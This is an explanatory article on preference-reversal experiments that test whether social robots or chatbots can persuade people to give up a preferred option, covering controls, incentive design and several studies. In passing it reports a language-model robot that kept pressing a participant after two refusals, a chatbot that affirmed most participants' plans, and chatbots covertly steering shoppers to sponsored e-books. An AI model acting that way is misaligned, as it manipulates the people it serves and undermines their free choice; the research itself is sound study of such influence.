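# Testing whether an AI agent can change a person's choice: rank-then-persuade experiments with real rewards

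## What is a preference-reversal test of persuasion?

A preference-reversal test of persuasion is an experiment that measures whether an artificial agent can get people to switch from an option they prefer to one they like less. Participants first say which of several options they prefer. An agent, usually a social robot or a chatbot built on a language model, then argues for a less preferred option or offers them something for taking it. Finally, the participants make a choice with real consequences, in which they receive what they picked, pay for it, or give real money away.

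A robot that adapts to its user has to learn what the user prefers, either by asking (a stated preference) or by watching what the user does (a revealed preference). In *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, Franklin and Ashton (2022) argue that the robot's adapted behaviour then changes the user's behaviour, and with it the user's preferences. They ran no experiment. Testing part of this claim is one reason to use a preference-reversal design, which records a stated preference before the agent speaks and a choice afterwards.

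### One participant, step by step

Suppose an experimenter in a laboratory shows a participant, Nadia, four small prizes of similar value and asks her to rank them. She ranks a bag of coffee first, then a mug, a notebook and a pair of socks. The experimenter records the full order as her *baseline ranking*, the order of preference a participant gives before the agent tries to persuade her.

The experimenters now need a *target option*, the option that the agent will promote. They have decided in advance to use each participant's third choice, which for Nadia is the notebook. This fixed rule stops anyone from picking whichever prize looks easiest to sell. The third choice is a compromise, because Nadia might like her second choice almost as much as her first, so a switch would mean little, and she might dislike her last choice so much that no argument could persuade her to take it.

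*Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) used a different rule for choosing the target. Participants divided resources among several options, and the robot was prompted to push for whichever had received the least. The measure is graded, because a participant can move some Swiss francs towards the target without abandoning her favourite. The choice of target may also affect how the agent argues, since the study suggests that this instruction may have made the robot rather cautious.

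The agent then talks with Nadia, telling her that the notebook has good paper and will outlast the coffee. The experimenters keep a transcript and note how long the conversation took and how often the agent tried to persuade her. These records are mostly a check that the equipment worked when the robot is scripted, but they matter more with a language model, because no two participants hear quite the same thing. The robot in *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* varied in assertiveness from one person to the next, and it kept trying to persuade one participant after two clear refusals.

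Nadia then makes her final choice. She picks the notebook and takes it home. The experimenter records which prize she chose and whether it was the target, and afterwards gives her a questionnaire about the agent.

Her case counts as one switch. The *switch rate* is the share of participants who ranked another option above the target but ended up choosing the target. A participant who changes her choice from the coffee to the mug does not add to the switch rate, because the agent was not promoting the mug.

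A switch rate means little by itself, since people sometimes change their answers with no persuader present. The experimenters therefore need a comparison group, ideally one that they form by random assignment, whose members rank the prizes and choose among them without hearing the sales pitch. The *persuasion effect* is the difference between the two groups:

persuasion effect = switch rate with persuasion − switch rate without persuasion

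Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 people who hear the agent end up with their third choice, and that 8 of 100 in the comparison group do too. The switch rate with persuasion is 30%, and the persuasion effect is 22 percentage points. Because this effect is measured across the group, we can't tell from it whether the agent changed Nadia's choice or she would have taken the notebook anyway. It is also a net effect, so if the pitch irritated a few people who would otherwise have chosen the notebook, the agent must have won over more than 22 in every 100.

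A related method, the *steering design*, leaves out the ranking. Experimenters randomly assign which option is promoted and compare how often different groups choose it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let people pick an e-book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored title about 20% of the time. Such an experiment can show that an agent shifted a group's choices, but not that any particular person gave up something she had said she preferred.

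### Why an observed choice as well as a questionnaire

People's ratings of how persuasive an agent was may not match what they do after talking to it. A preference-reversal test therefore records their choices, although asking only for ratings would be easier.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how they would split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. The researchers promised to pay out the prize as the winner had decided. Some participants first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without any discussion. Those who had an adviser stated a non-binding preference before the conversation.

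On the questionnaire, participants rated the chatbot's advice as more convincing than the human advice, with averages of 5.01 and 3.45. They also said that it had changed their minds more (2.92 against 2.43), but this gap was small and was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at people who believed that their human adviser was human. The donations did not follow the ratings. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to no one, and none of these differences was statistically significant. A reader who saw only the questionnaire would have concluded that the chatbot had more influence.

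The transcripts suggest why the chatbot got good ratings. It wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the human advisers, and gave more facts and reasons. It was also more agreeable. Among the chatbot advisers, 87% affirmed what the participant was doing or planning, compared with 47% of the human advisers. People can find advice very convincing when it supports a decision they have already made, even though it doesn't change that decision.

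This result does not show that chatbots cannot change donations. Neither kind of adviser was told to push in a particular direction, and when they named a sum, it was almost the same, £36.70 for the chatbot and £35.90 for the humans. The statistical support for "no difference" was also only weak to moderate. Maier and colleagues did show that a large gap in perceived persuasiveness can exist with no detectable gap in behaviour, which is reason enough to measure behaviour.

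Questionnaires can also miss real influence. People cannot report an influence they did not notice, and most of the shoppers whom the chatbots steered in the e-book experiments noticed no bias. Ratings may also fail to distinguish one method of persuasion from another. *Investigating Reward/Punishment Strategies in the Persuasiveness of Social Robots* (Hashemian, Couto and colleagues, 2020) compared a robot that offered rewards with one that punished. People took a less desirable option but rated the two strategies alike for warmth and discomfort.

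The questionnaire is still useful because Nadia's choice shows only that she left with the notebook, not why. She may have found the argument good, felt awkward about refusing, or wanted the conversation to end. Her answers afterwards are evidence of her reason, though they are fallible.

### The older meaning of "preference reversal"

In research on decision-making, "preference reversal" has an older meaning that involves no persuader. It refers to people choosing one gamble over another and then putting a higher price on the gamble they turned down.

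The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) demonstrated the effect in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. One of their pairs looked like this:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 0.99 to win $4 | 0.01 to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier bet | 0.33 to win $16 | 0.67 to lose $2 | $3.94 |

The two bets have almost the same expected value, which is the average result over many plays. It is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 for the safer bet and 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94 for the riskier one. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose the bet they would rather play from each of several such pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined that they owned each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If a single underlying preference drove both answers,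 each student should have set a higher price on the bet he chose.

The students very often asked more for the bet they had not chosen. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) asked more for the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Across all choices, students who chose the safer bet later asked more for the riskier one about 83% of the time. When they chose the riskier bet, they asked more for the safer one only about 6% of the time.

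That lopsidedness is hard to put down to carelessness. Lichtenstein and Slovic checked with a small model. Let *p* be the probability that a person truly prefers the safer bet, *r* the probability that she slips when choosing, and *s* the probability that she slips when pricing. She will then choose the safer bet and put the higher price on the riskier one with probability

*p*(1 − *r*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*r*(1 − *s*)

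The first term covers people who truly prefer the safer bet but slip when pricing, and the second covers people who truly prefer the riskier bet but slip when choosing. Similar formulas give the other three combinations of answers. To fit the students' answers, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to equal 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25 for any probability *p*. Even at *p* = 0.5, which comes closest, random slips would produce the two kinds of reversal equally often, whereas one kind made up 42.5% of all responses and the other 3.1%.

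Real stakes did not remove the effect either. In a third experiment, 14 students received long individual instructions and played the bets for money. Six reversed whenever they could, and another five did so some of the time. Eight years later, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott still found reversals in experiments that their paper, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), describes as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics".

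Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the pattern to how people work out their answers. When people price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, which inflates the price of a bet with a big prize. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the bets feature by feature, so the chance of winning counts for more. The wording of the price question also matters. When a second group of students, with a different set of bets, gave the highest price they would pay instead of the lowest at which they would sell, the predicted reversals fell to about half of the cases in which they had chosen the safer bet.

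In a persuasion experiment, the baseline ranking is a stated preference, which can depend on how the experimenter asks for it. If Nadia had begun by pricing each prize and ended by picking one, she might have priced the coffee highest because good coffee is expensive, but still picked the notebook because she needs one. Her record would then show a switch to the target option even if the agent had said nothing.

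Experimenters can guard against this by asking the same kind of question both times, such as "which of these would you most like to take home?" A comparison group that answers the same two questions without being persuaded also helps, because switches caused by the change of question will occur in that group too and can be subtracted from the persuasion effect. Subtraction does not correct a mistaken first ranking, however. If pricing put the wrong prize at the top of Nadia's list, she would already have picked the notebook, and the agent spent the conversation promoting her own favourite to her.

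## Can a robot get people to give up the option they ranked first?

Several experiments have shown people revising an answer after a robot disagreed with it, but few involved a real choice between things people wanted. A group in Lisbon ran a series of experiments that did, in which the robot mostly offered a reward or imposed a penalty. People took the less desirable option, but it is hard to tell whether the robot persuaded them or just made that option worth more.

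### Ranking, talking and ranking again

Much of this research grew out of the survival task, an exercise for human teams. Participants imagine that they have landed in a desert or on the moon, and rank items by how much each would help them stay alive. They then discuss the list with their teammates and rank the items again, and the change shows how much the discussion influenced them. Robotics researchers replaced the teammates with a robot, as in *Designing Persuasive Robots* (Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu, 2012), which examined the robot's vocal and nonverbal cues. *A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots* (Liu, Tetteroo and Markopoulos, 2022) cites it as one of two experiments in which a robot that combined speech with body language won more compliance than one that used either alone.

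In *Listen to My Body* (2017), Artstein, Traum and colleagues gave 40 adults the moon task, the desert task and a task of ranking artworks in the order they would save them from a burning museum. Participants discussed each survival list with one agent and the artworks with both. The agents were Niki, a small humanoid Nao robot, and Julie, a virtual human who was only a voice and a still picture during the ranking tasks. A hidden operator chose their lines from a prepared set, which robotics researchers call the "Wizard of Oz" technique. Each agent defended a ranking that the researchers had fixed in advance.

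The researchers measured influence with the Kendall τ distance, which counts the pairs of items that appear in opposite orders in two rankings and is easiest to read as a share of all pairs. Nadia's baseline ranking is coffee, mug, notebook and socks. If the agent's ranking is notebook, coffee, mug and socks, they disagree about two of the six pairs (coffee against notebook, and mug against notebook), so the distance is 2/6, or 0.33. If Nadia moves the notebook above the mug after the conversation, they disagree about only one pair and the distance falls to 0.17. The agent has influenced her ranking, but coffee is still at the top and she would still take it home. A re-ranking experiment can therefore find a lot of influence even if nobody gives up their first choice.

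In all three tasks, participants' rankings moved towards the agent's, and the shift was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001 in each). The robot and the voice did not differ significantly in influence, although three quarters of participants said they would rather talk to Niki again, and participants rated Niki as more persuasive. As with the donations in Maier and colleagues' experiment, the ratings did not match the agents' measured influence. Participants also felt more rapport with Niki, but rapport did not predict how far their rankings moved. Artstein and colleagues cite two earlier survival-task studies with a similar result, in which a robot's body made people like it or engage with it more without making it measurably more persuasive.

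A short ice-breaker conversation with the agent, about things like travel and favourite music, did seem to matter. Participants moved further towards that agent's ranking in the survival task that followed. But the ice-breaker always came before the second survival task, so practice may explain some of the difference.

The experiment had no control group that ranked the items twice without talking to an agent. This is a serious gap in the survival tasks, because the agents' rankings there followed expert opinion, and a participant who just thought for longer about surviving in a desert might have moved in the same direction. The artwork task is better evidence because it has no expert answer and participants still moved towards the agents' rankings, though the statistical evidence was weaker than for the survival tasks. Participants received $40 for taking part, and their rankings had no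 consequences for them in any of the three tasks.

### Choosing first, then hearing the robot disagree

*Mind in the Machine* (Lefkeli, Akgun and colleagues, 2018) came closer to a preference-reversal design. In the study, 49 students sat in front of Cozmo, a small toy robot, and chose between two colours or designs of the same item of clothing. On seven of the ten questions, Cozmo recommended the item the student had just turned down, and the student could then keep or change their choice. On the other three, Cozmo agreed with the student. A parallel set of ten questions had correct answers, and students had to pick the price tag that showed the bigger discount.

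The researchers varied how much emotion Cozmo displayed and how capable of planning and acting it seemed. Students changed more of their clothing choices when Cozmo showed more emotion (p < 0.05). I would not put much weight on this result, because the statistics and the follow-up analysis give it little support.

The reported test has 28 degrees of freedom, a number that depends on how many people are in the analysis. For 49 students in four groups, it should be 45. The reported 28 fits a later analysis of 34 students that also adjusted for what they had expected of a robot. In that analysis, the effect of emotion on clothing choices was no longer significant. In the discount task, students instead changed more answers when Cozmo acted capable and unemotional. But they rated the "capable" and "less capable" versions about the same, so the attempt to vary how capable Cozmo seemed had failed.

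The procedure also makes it hard to say how many changes Cozmo caused. Students could change their answer only after Cozmo had disagreed with them, and being offered the change may have led them to think their first answer was wrong. A comparison group that saw "would you like to change your answer?" on the screen, with no recommendation, would have shown how much of the switching came from the question. The students took part for course credit, and the published procedure doesn't include a step in which anyone received the clothing.

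Saunderson and Nejat (2021) did use money in the experiment reported in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*. A humanoid robot called Pepper worked with 32 people on difficult attention and memory tasks. Participants gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The University of Toronto, where the researchers worked, reports that participants did the tasks once with a financial reward for correct answers and once with a penalty for wrong ones. Saunderson ran the session for half of the participants and introduced Pepper as a helper, while Pepper ran it alone for the other half.

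The researchers had expected the robot in charge to be more persuasive, but found the opposite. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that the helper persuaded about 60% of both men and women, while the robot in charge persuaded about 25% of men and 45% of women. With roughly 16 people in each role, the difference between men and women rests on very few participants. The two roles also differed in more than authority. People who met Pepper in charge found no human experimenter in the room, and Saunderson, watching by camera, saw that most of them were uncomfortable at first. Their unease may have made them less willing to listen, regardless of how they felt about a robot having authority.

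Participants followed Pepper more often when correct answers earned money than when wrong answers cost money. Saunderson and Nejat explain this with prospect theory, in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and take risks when they stand to lose. If participants saw Pepper's answer as safer than their own, they would choose it when trying to earn a reward and risk their own answer when trying to avoid a penalty.

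Participants in this experiment earned money only for correct answers, whether or not they agreed with Pepper. But a person who half remembers a sequence and accepts Pepper's version is using the robot as a source of information, and she gives up nothing she wanted. When Nadia says she likes the coffee best, she is stating a preference, so there is no fact for her to get wrong.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction*, two small robots tried to influence people's guesses in a jelly-bean game. Saunderson told Popular Science that emotional appeals, such as "I'll be happy if you do this", worked better than logical ones, such as a claim to count perfectly. People responded to the emotional appeals even though they knew the robots had no such feelings. These appeals offer the listener the satisfaction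 of pleasing someone, which is a kind of reward, but no information about the jelly beans.

### The Lisbon experiments

Mojgan Hashemian and her colleagues in Lisbon built their robots around this idea of offering people something. They started from *social power*, which they define as the ability to get someone to do what she would not do without it. The psychologists John French and Bertram Raven described five sources, or bases, of such power in 1959:

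- **Reward:** the ability to give people something they want.
- **Coercion:** the ability to punish them.
- **Legitimacy:** an accepted right to tell them what to do.
- **Expertise:** knowledge that they lack.
- **Reference:** their liking for someone, or their wish to be like that person.

Social power is defined by comparing what a person does with what she would have done otherwise, so testing for it requires a comparison group. Payment also counts, so a robot that pays Nadia enough to take the notebook has power over her in this sense, even if she still prefers the coffee.

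*Social Power in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hashemian, Paiva and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 51 people each sat at a table with two identical-looking robots and three identical boxes of coffee capsules. Each robot promoted the box in front of it. One, the Expert, gave information about the quality of its coffee. The other, the Joker, told jokes, which the researchers counted as a social reward. The third box stood between the robots with no name on it, and neither robot promoted it. Participants could not see what was in any of the boxes. They listened to both robots and then made a real choice. Because the robots had different voices, the researchers swapped the roles so that each voice played the Expert equally often.

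The researchers reasoned that if people chose at random, a third of them, or 17 people, would take each box. They expected the robots to draw people away from the middle box. They concluded that the two robots were similarly persuasive, though participants saw them as differing in warmth and competence. The published summary does not include the number of people who took each box.

Participants had no first choice to give up, so this was not a preference-reversal test. The middle box was also a weak comparison. If 25 people had taken the Joker's coffee, 25 the Expert's and one the middle one, the jokes and the information might have persuaded them, or they might have avoided the only box that nobody had told them anything about. Hashemian (2019), in *Persuasive Social Robots using Social Power Dynamics*, acknowledges that the experiment could not show which robot was more persuasive, or why,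 and lists the lack of a control group as a problem to solve next.

In the next experiment, Hashemian and colleagues compared rewards and punishments and included a control condition. People took a less desirable option. The punishment was for refusing the robot's request, according to Hashemian's Intel DevMesh project page, *Social Power in Human-Robot Interaction*. *Persuasive Social Robots using Reward/Coercion Strategies* (2020), a short report on the experiment, says that there were 90 participants and that the choice was real.

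Of the experiments described so far, this comes closest to the one with Nadia and the notebook. But the two papers' abstracts omit much of what a reader needs to judge it, including the options, the robot's words, the size of the reward, the switch rates and who decided that the option was less desirable. If each participant had ranked it lower, those who took it gave up a stated preference. If the researchers chose it as something most people would like less, some participants may have preferred it from the start.

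In the last experiment of the series (2021), the robot tried three times to persuade each person, with no reward, a low one or a high one. This is probably the game described on the project page, in which the robot used in-game rewards to get players to take a more challenging option. *Building Persuasive Robots with Social Power Strategies* (Hashemian, Couto and colleagues, 2023) brings the three experiments together. Its abstract reports that the effect did not fade over time and might even strengthen in some circumstances, although with repeated attempts an earlier decision can carry over into the next. It also reports that stronger power did not necessarily lead to more persuasion. Like the earlier abstracts, it gives no switch rates.

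### Is the robot persuading or paying?

Suppose a participant values her first choice at €3.00 and the target option at €2.60. The robot offers her €0.50 to take the target. The target and the payment are together worth €3.10 to her, so she switches. The experimenter records a switch even though she values both prizes the same as before, and the same offer on a printed card would have worked just as well.

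The same reasoning can be written as a rule. Let *d* be the difference in value between her first choice and the target, *b* the bonus for switching, and *s* the amount that the robot's talk adds to the target in her eyes. She switches when

*b* + *s* > *d*

In the example, *d* is €0.40 and *b* is €0.50, so she switches even if *s* is zero. Without the bonus, she would switch only if the robot's talk were worth more than €0.40 to her.

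A penalty works the same way. If the robot takes €0.50 from her for keeping her first choice, that choice is worth €2.50, less than the target's €2.60. So the objection applies to both the reward and punishment conditions of the 2020 experiment. It doesn't apply to the Joker's jokes, because participants heard them before choosing. A gift like that may make people grateful or put them in a good mood, but it adds the same amount to every option.

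The finding about stronger power is some evidence against the payment explanation. If people switched only for the reward, a higher reward should make more of them switch, because it would also outweigh larger gaps in value between their two options. But even then, a higher reward could fail to produce more switches. For example, if half of the participants have a gap of less than €0.40 and the other half have a gap of more than €2.00, a bonus of either €0.50 or €1.00 would be enough for only the first half. Rewards inside a game may also be worth so little to the players that a "high" reward is hardly different from a "low" one. And an experiment with too few participants can miss a real difference.

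### When extra money puts people off

A larger reward can also make people suspicious. Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) tested this in *Too good to be true*. At a university in New Zealand, a Nao robot on a table called out to passers-by that it had some cookies left over from a meal with friends, and offered them one. It also offered some of them $2 to eat the cookie. In other sessions, a man in his twenties made the same offers. A separate group of Americans read about the situation online, saw a photograph and said what they would do.

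In every version, adding money made people less likely to accept. The percentages below follow from the statistical model that Lebrun and colleagues published.

| Who made the offer | Accepted the cookie alone | Accepted the cookie with $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, in person | 61% | 30% |
| Human, in person | 65% | 24% |
| Robot, imagined online | 53% | 40% |
| Human, imagined online | 26% | 12% |

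When the robot made the offer in person, 34 of 56 people accepted the plain cookie and 18 of 60 accepted the cookie with money. When the researchers asked people to explain their decision, 7 of those the robot had offered the plain cookie mentioned suspicion, such as a fear that something was wrong with the cookie, compared with 28 of those it had also offered $2. Across the in-person sessions, 12 people took the cookie but left the coin.

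Lebrun and colleagues call these imagined drawbacks "phantom costs". They argue that people expect others to act out of self-interest, and imagine hidden costs when someone makes an offer that breaks this expectation without a good enough explanation. The online ratings fit this account. People thought the robot was more likely to have hidden reasons when it offered money (3.97 on a seven-point scale, against 2.84 without money), and those who found its explanation better suspected fewer hidden reasons.

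Suppose the participant in the earlier example suspects that the €0.50 is offered because something is wrong with the target. If this suspicion takes €0.30 off the target's value, the target is worth €2.60 + €0.50 − €0.30 = €2.80, and she keeps her first choice. If a bigger bonus makes her more suspicious, the extra money and the extra suspicion may cancel out, and an experimenter would see no difference between a low reward and a high one even though the money mattered to everyone. The Lisbon finding therefore does not rule out that payment affects people's choices.

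It is uncertain how well the cookie result carries over to a laboratory. The passers-by did not know that they were in a study, and the researchers removed nine people who had guessed. Someone who has signed a consent form may be less suspicious of a robot that gives out money, because she knows that researchers often pay participants. The in-person percentages also describe only people who stopped for the robot. Another 388 noticed it and walked on, compared with 17 who did this to the man. Nobody in the study ranked anything, so it shows how an unexplained payment affects people's response to an offer, but not how it affects a choice between a favourite and a second-best option.

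### What a condition without a reward isolates

The simplest way to take payment out of the experiment is to have the robot make its case and offer nothing. If more people switch than in a comparison group that meets no robot, the robot's behaviour must have moved them, since there was no bonus to collect. To learn what the money does, experimenters also need a group that gets the bonus without the robot, for example from a printed card. That makes four groups. The switch rates here are invented, but they match the earlier example in which 30% switched with persuasion and 8% without:

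| | No bonus | €0.50 for taking the target |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 8% | 26% |
| Robot | 12% | 30% |

An experimenter who ran only the group with neither robot nor bonus and the group with both would report a persuasion effect of 22 percentage points. In the full table, the bonus accounts for 18 of those points and the robot for 4. If 45% of the group with both had switched, the combined effect of the robot and the bonus would have been larger than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because people trust an offer more when someone explains it.

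In the third Lisbon experiment, the attempts without a reward give the most direct evidence about persuasion. Comparing them with the rewarded attempts shows what the reward added. Showing that the robot could persuade people without a reward would also require a comparison with people it did not try to persuade.

Even without a reward, the robot combines reasons, a request that may be awkward to refuse, and its physical presence. *The robot made me do it* (2020) separated the robot's presence from its encouragement. Participants played a game in which they weighed the risk of bursting a balloon against a possible payout. Some played alone, some beside a silent robot, and some beside a robot that urged them to take risks. Those the robot encouraged took more risks, but those beside the silent robot did not. Participants did not rank any options beforehand, but a silent robot could also serve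 as a control in a preference-reversal test.

Hashemian was concerned that a control robot with no source of power might seem inactive next to the others, and that people might respond badly to it for that reason. A persuasive robot could then look effective only because the control robot was dull. One way around this is to have the control robot talk just as much, but about something unrelated to the choice.

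In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots*, a Pepper robot used lines written by a language model to try to persuade participants without paying them. It gave reasons in almost every attempt and went into more depth only when participants asked. Of its 36 suggestions, 32 named a specific change in Swiss francs, usually a small one. It never harshly criticised anyone's decision, and participants did not find it especially dominant. A robot like this can't reward people for changing their allocation, though some may still move a few francs to be polite.

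## How are the ranking and the final choice made to count?

When the prizes are imaginary, participants lose nothing by agreeing with a robot to be polite. Experimenters therefore try to make each answer *consequential*, so that it decides what the participant receives, pays or gives away, and the procedure *incentive-compatible*, so that participants do best by answering truthfully. This is easy with a single choice. In a preference-reversal test, however, participants give two answers about the same prizes, and basing the reward on one can leave the other with no consequences.

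### How far do imaginary choices differ from real ones?

Most of the evidence comes from pricing research that compares what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when the purchase is real. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 such studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. Their model predicts that people asked directly will overstate by 9% for everyday goods and by 28% for specialty goods, which they put more effort into choosing.

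Other reviews, which deal largely with public goods such as environmental services, found larger gaps. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) found a typical stated value 1.35 times the real one, with a few studies far above that. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 87 studies, puts stated values at about twice the real ones.

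People can overstate the prices they would pay without changing how they rank the items. Suppose the coffee is worth €3.00 to Nadia and the notebook €2.60. If she overstates both by 21%, she names €3.63 and €3.15, and the coffee still ranks first. Persuasion may also work differently when the choice has no real consequences, which is a bigger worry for a preference-reversal test.

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, explains why these are separate problems. In the earlier example with real prizes, 30% of people switched after hearing the agent and 8% switched without it. With imaginary prizes, the rates might be 42% and 20%. Both would be 12 points too high, but the persuasion effect would still be 22 points. The rates might instead be 45% and 8%, which would raise the effect to 37 points. In that case, an experimenter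 who compared real and imaginary prizes only in the group without an agent would see no difference and might wrongly conclude that real prizes were unnecessary.

Fitzgerald reanalysed experiments that varied both whether the stakes were real and another factor. In one, which also tested whether shopping in virtual reality changed what people bought, people were 18 percentage points more likely to buy a yogurt when the purchase was imaginary. Imaginary stakes altered the effect of virtual reality by less than a third as much, and that change was not statistically significant. In another, people dividing five euros gave away about nine points more when the money was imaginary. The effect of describing the task as "giving" moved in the opposite direction, but this estimate was imprecise. The average gap between real and imaginary choices is therefore a poor guide to how imaginary stakes will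 alter a particular effect.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) summarises a 2002 experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which people chose between gambles. They became more cautious as the stakes rose when they would actually receive the payoffs, but not when the payoffs were imaginary.

Imaginary prizes could bias a persuasion experiment in either direction. People lose nothing by pleasing the agent, which could inflate the effect, but they also have less reason to pay attention, which could shrink it. Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis (2026), in *Real incentives really matter*, found that imaginary incentives produced much less effort than real ones. Such comparisons may understate the difference, because participants don't always believe that the money is imaginary. In *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, a study of 299 people, many who read standard instructions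 about hypothetical payment still expected real money.

### Handing over one choice, or one of several

The simplest procedure is to let Nadia choose a prize and give it to her. A single choice with a real reward is always incentive-compatible, as Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2014) note in *Incentives in Experiments*, because a false answer gets her something she likes less. Other research on people making decisions with AI usually offers a cash bonus, according to the review *Incentive-Tuning* (2026). A bonus for correct answers would not work here because neither the coffee nor the notebook is a correct answer, so the prize itself has to be the incentive.

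Paying for several choices is harder because one choice can affect another. Suppose Nadia chooses between the coffee and the notebook, then between the coffee and the mug, and keeps both things she picks. She likes the coffee best but doesn't want two bags, so she picks the coffee first and then the mug. Her second choice makes it look as if she prefers the mug. In a similar example from Ohio State University, a person who dislikes risk might still choose a stock over a safe treasury bill every time, because a portfolio of many stocks can be fairly safe.

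Experimenters avoid this by letting the participant make all her decisions, then drawing one at random and carrying out only that one. Nadia can't win two prizes, so she has no reason to balance one choice against another. Azrieli and colleagues proved that this is essentially the only incentive-compatible way to pay for several decisions if experimenters assume only *monotonicity*. Monotonicity means that a person never picks one gamble when another would give her a result she likes at least as much on every draw, and more on some.

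### Making every place in the ranking count

If the experimenter promised Nadia whatever she ranked first, she would have a reason to put the coffee at the top but no reason to order the other three prizes carefully. Their order matters because the agent will promote her third choice. The sample instructions in *Eliciting a Ranking* solve this problem by telling participants that the experimenter will draw two options at random and give them the one they ranked higher. Since any two prizes might be drawn, participants have a reason to rank all of them carefully.

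Suppose the mug is worth €2.80 to Nadia and the socks €1.50. The table shows what she receives if she ranks the prizes truthfully, and what she receives if she falsely moves the notebook to the top.

| Prizes drawn | Truthful ranking | Notebook falsely first |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee and mug | Coffee, €3.00 | Coffee, €3.00 |
| Coffee and notebook | Coffee, €3.00 | Notebook, €2.60 |
| Coffee and socks | Coffee, €3.00 | Coffee, €3.00 |
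| Mug and notebook | Mug, €2.80 | Notebook, €2.60 |
| Mug and socks | Mug, €2.80 | Mug, €2.80 |
| Notebook and socks | Notebook, €2.60 | Notebook, €2.60 |
| **Average** | **€2.87** | **€2.77** |

The false ranking leaves her worse off in two of the six draws and better off in none. Any false ranking can leave her worse off but never better off, however she feels about risk. But the penalty can be very small. If she swaps only the mug and the notebook, she loses €0.20 in one of the six draws, or about three cents on average. That swap would still make the mug her third choice, so the agent would promote the wrong prize.

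### Stating a price

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) procedure measures how much money a prize is worth to someone. Nadia states the most she would pay for the coffee. The experimenter then draws a price at random, say between €0 and €4. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys the coffee at that price. Otherwise she keeps her money.

The coffee is worth €3.00 to her. If she says €3.50 and the price is €3.30, she has to buy and loses €0.30. If she says €2.50 and the price is €2.80, she misses a purchase that would have left her €0.20 better off. At any other price, a false figure either makes no difference or leaves her worse off. She can't get a bargain by naming a low figure, because her figure doesn't affect the price.

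Small errors cost her very little here too. If every price between €0 and €4 is equally likely, a figure that is wrong by *e* euros matters only when the price falls between her figure and the true value. That happens with probability *e*/4, and she then loses *e*/2 on average, so the expected cost is

(*e*/4) × (*e*/2) = *e*²/8

A participant who misstates her value by 50 cents loses about three cents. Lusk (2004) found that the penalty is greatest when the random prices cluster around the person's true value. But *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* describes growing evidence that people's stated values shift with the range of prices the experimenter uses.

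Participants can also misunderstand the procedure. The economists Timothy Cason and Charles Plott suggested in 2014 that many people mistake it for an auction in which the winner pays her own bid, which would make a low bid sensible. Bull, Courty and colleagues broadly replicated their results in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (2019). In *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (2020), Healy recommends presenting it as a list of questions instead: "Would you rather have the coffee or €0.01?", "the coffee or €0.02?" and so on. Nadia names the amount at which she would start taking the money, and the experimenter draws one question and gives her what she chose. In this form, the BDM and the two-prize draw are the same procedure with different questions, and answering truthfully is best in both for the same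 reason.

Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021) compared these methods in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*. People rated or priced dozens of snack foods and then chose between pairs of them. One group's ratings had no consequences, another's could lead to a real food reward through a draw of two foods, and a third group used the BDM. In the laboratory, the non-incentivized ratings predicted 78% of later choices, the incentivized ratings 76% and the BDM prices 72%. In an online version, the figures were 74%, 73% and 71%.

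The BDM probably did worse because people's prices fell in a narrow range, which left many foods nearly equal. In a preference-reversal test, each wrong prediction could look like a change of mind. This is another reason, besides Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals, to start with a ranking rather than prices.

### Paying for both stages

If the experimenter gives Nadia only the item she chooses at the end, her ranking has no consequences, because she can override it a few minutes later. If the reward depends only on the ranking, her final choice is hypothetical. Rewarding both creates false switches. Nadia expects to get the coffee from her ranking, so she chooses the notebook at the end to have one of each, and the experimenter credits the agent with a switch it did not cause.

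A random draw between the two stages solves the problem:

1. The experimenter tells Nadia that there will be two parts, and that a die roll at the end will decide which one counts.
2. Nadia ranks the four prizes.
3. The agent talks to her.
4. She chooses one of the prizes.
5. The experimenter rolls the die. On a 1, 2 or 3, the experimenter draws two of the prizes and gives her the one she ranked higher. On a 4, 5 or 6, she gets her final choice.

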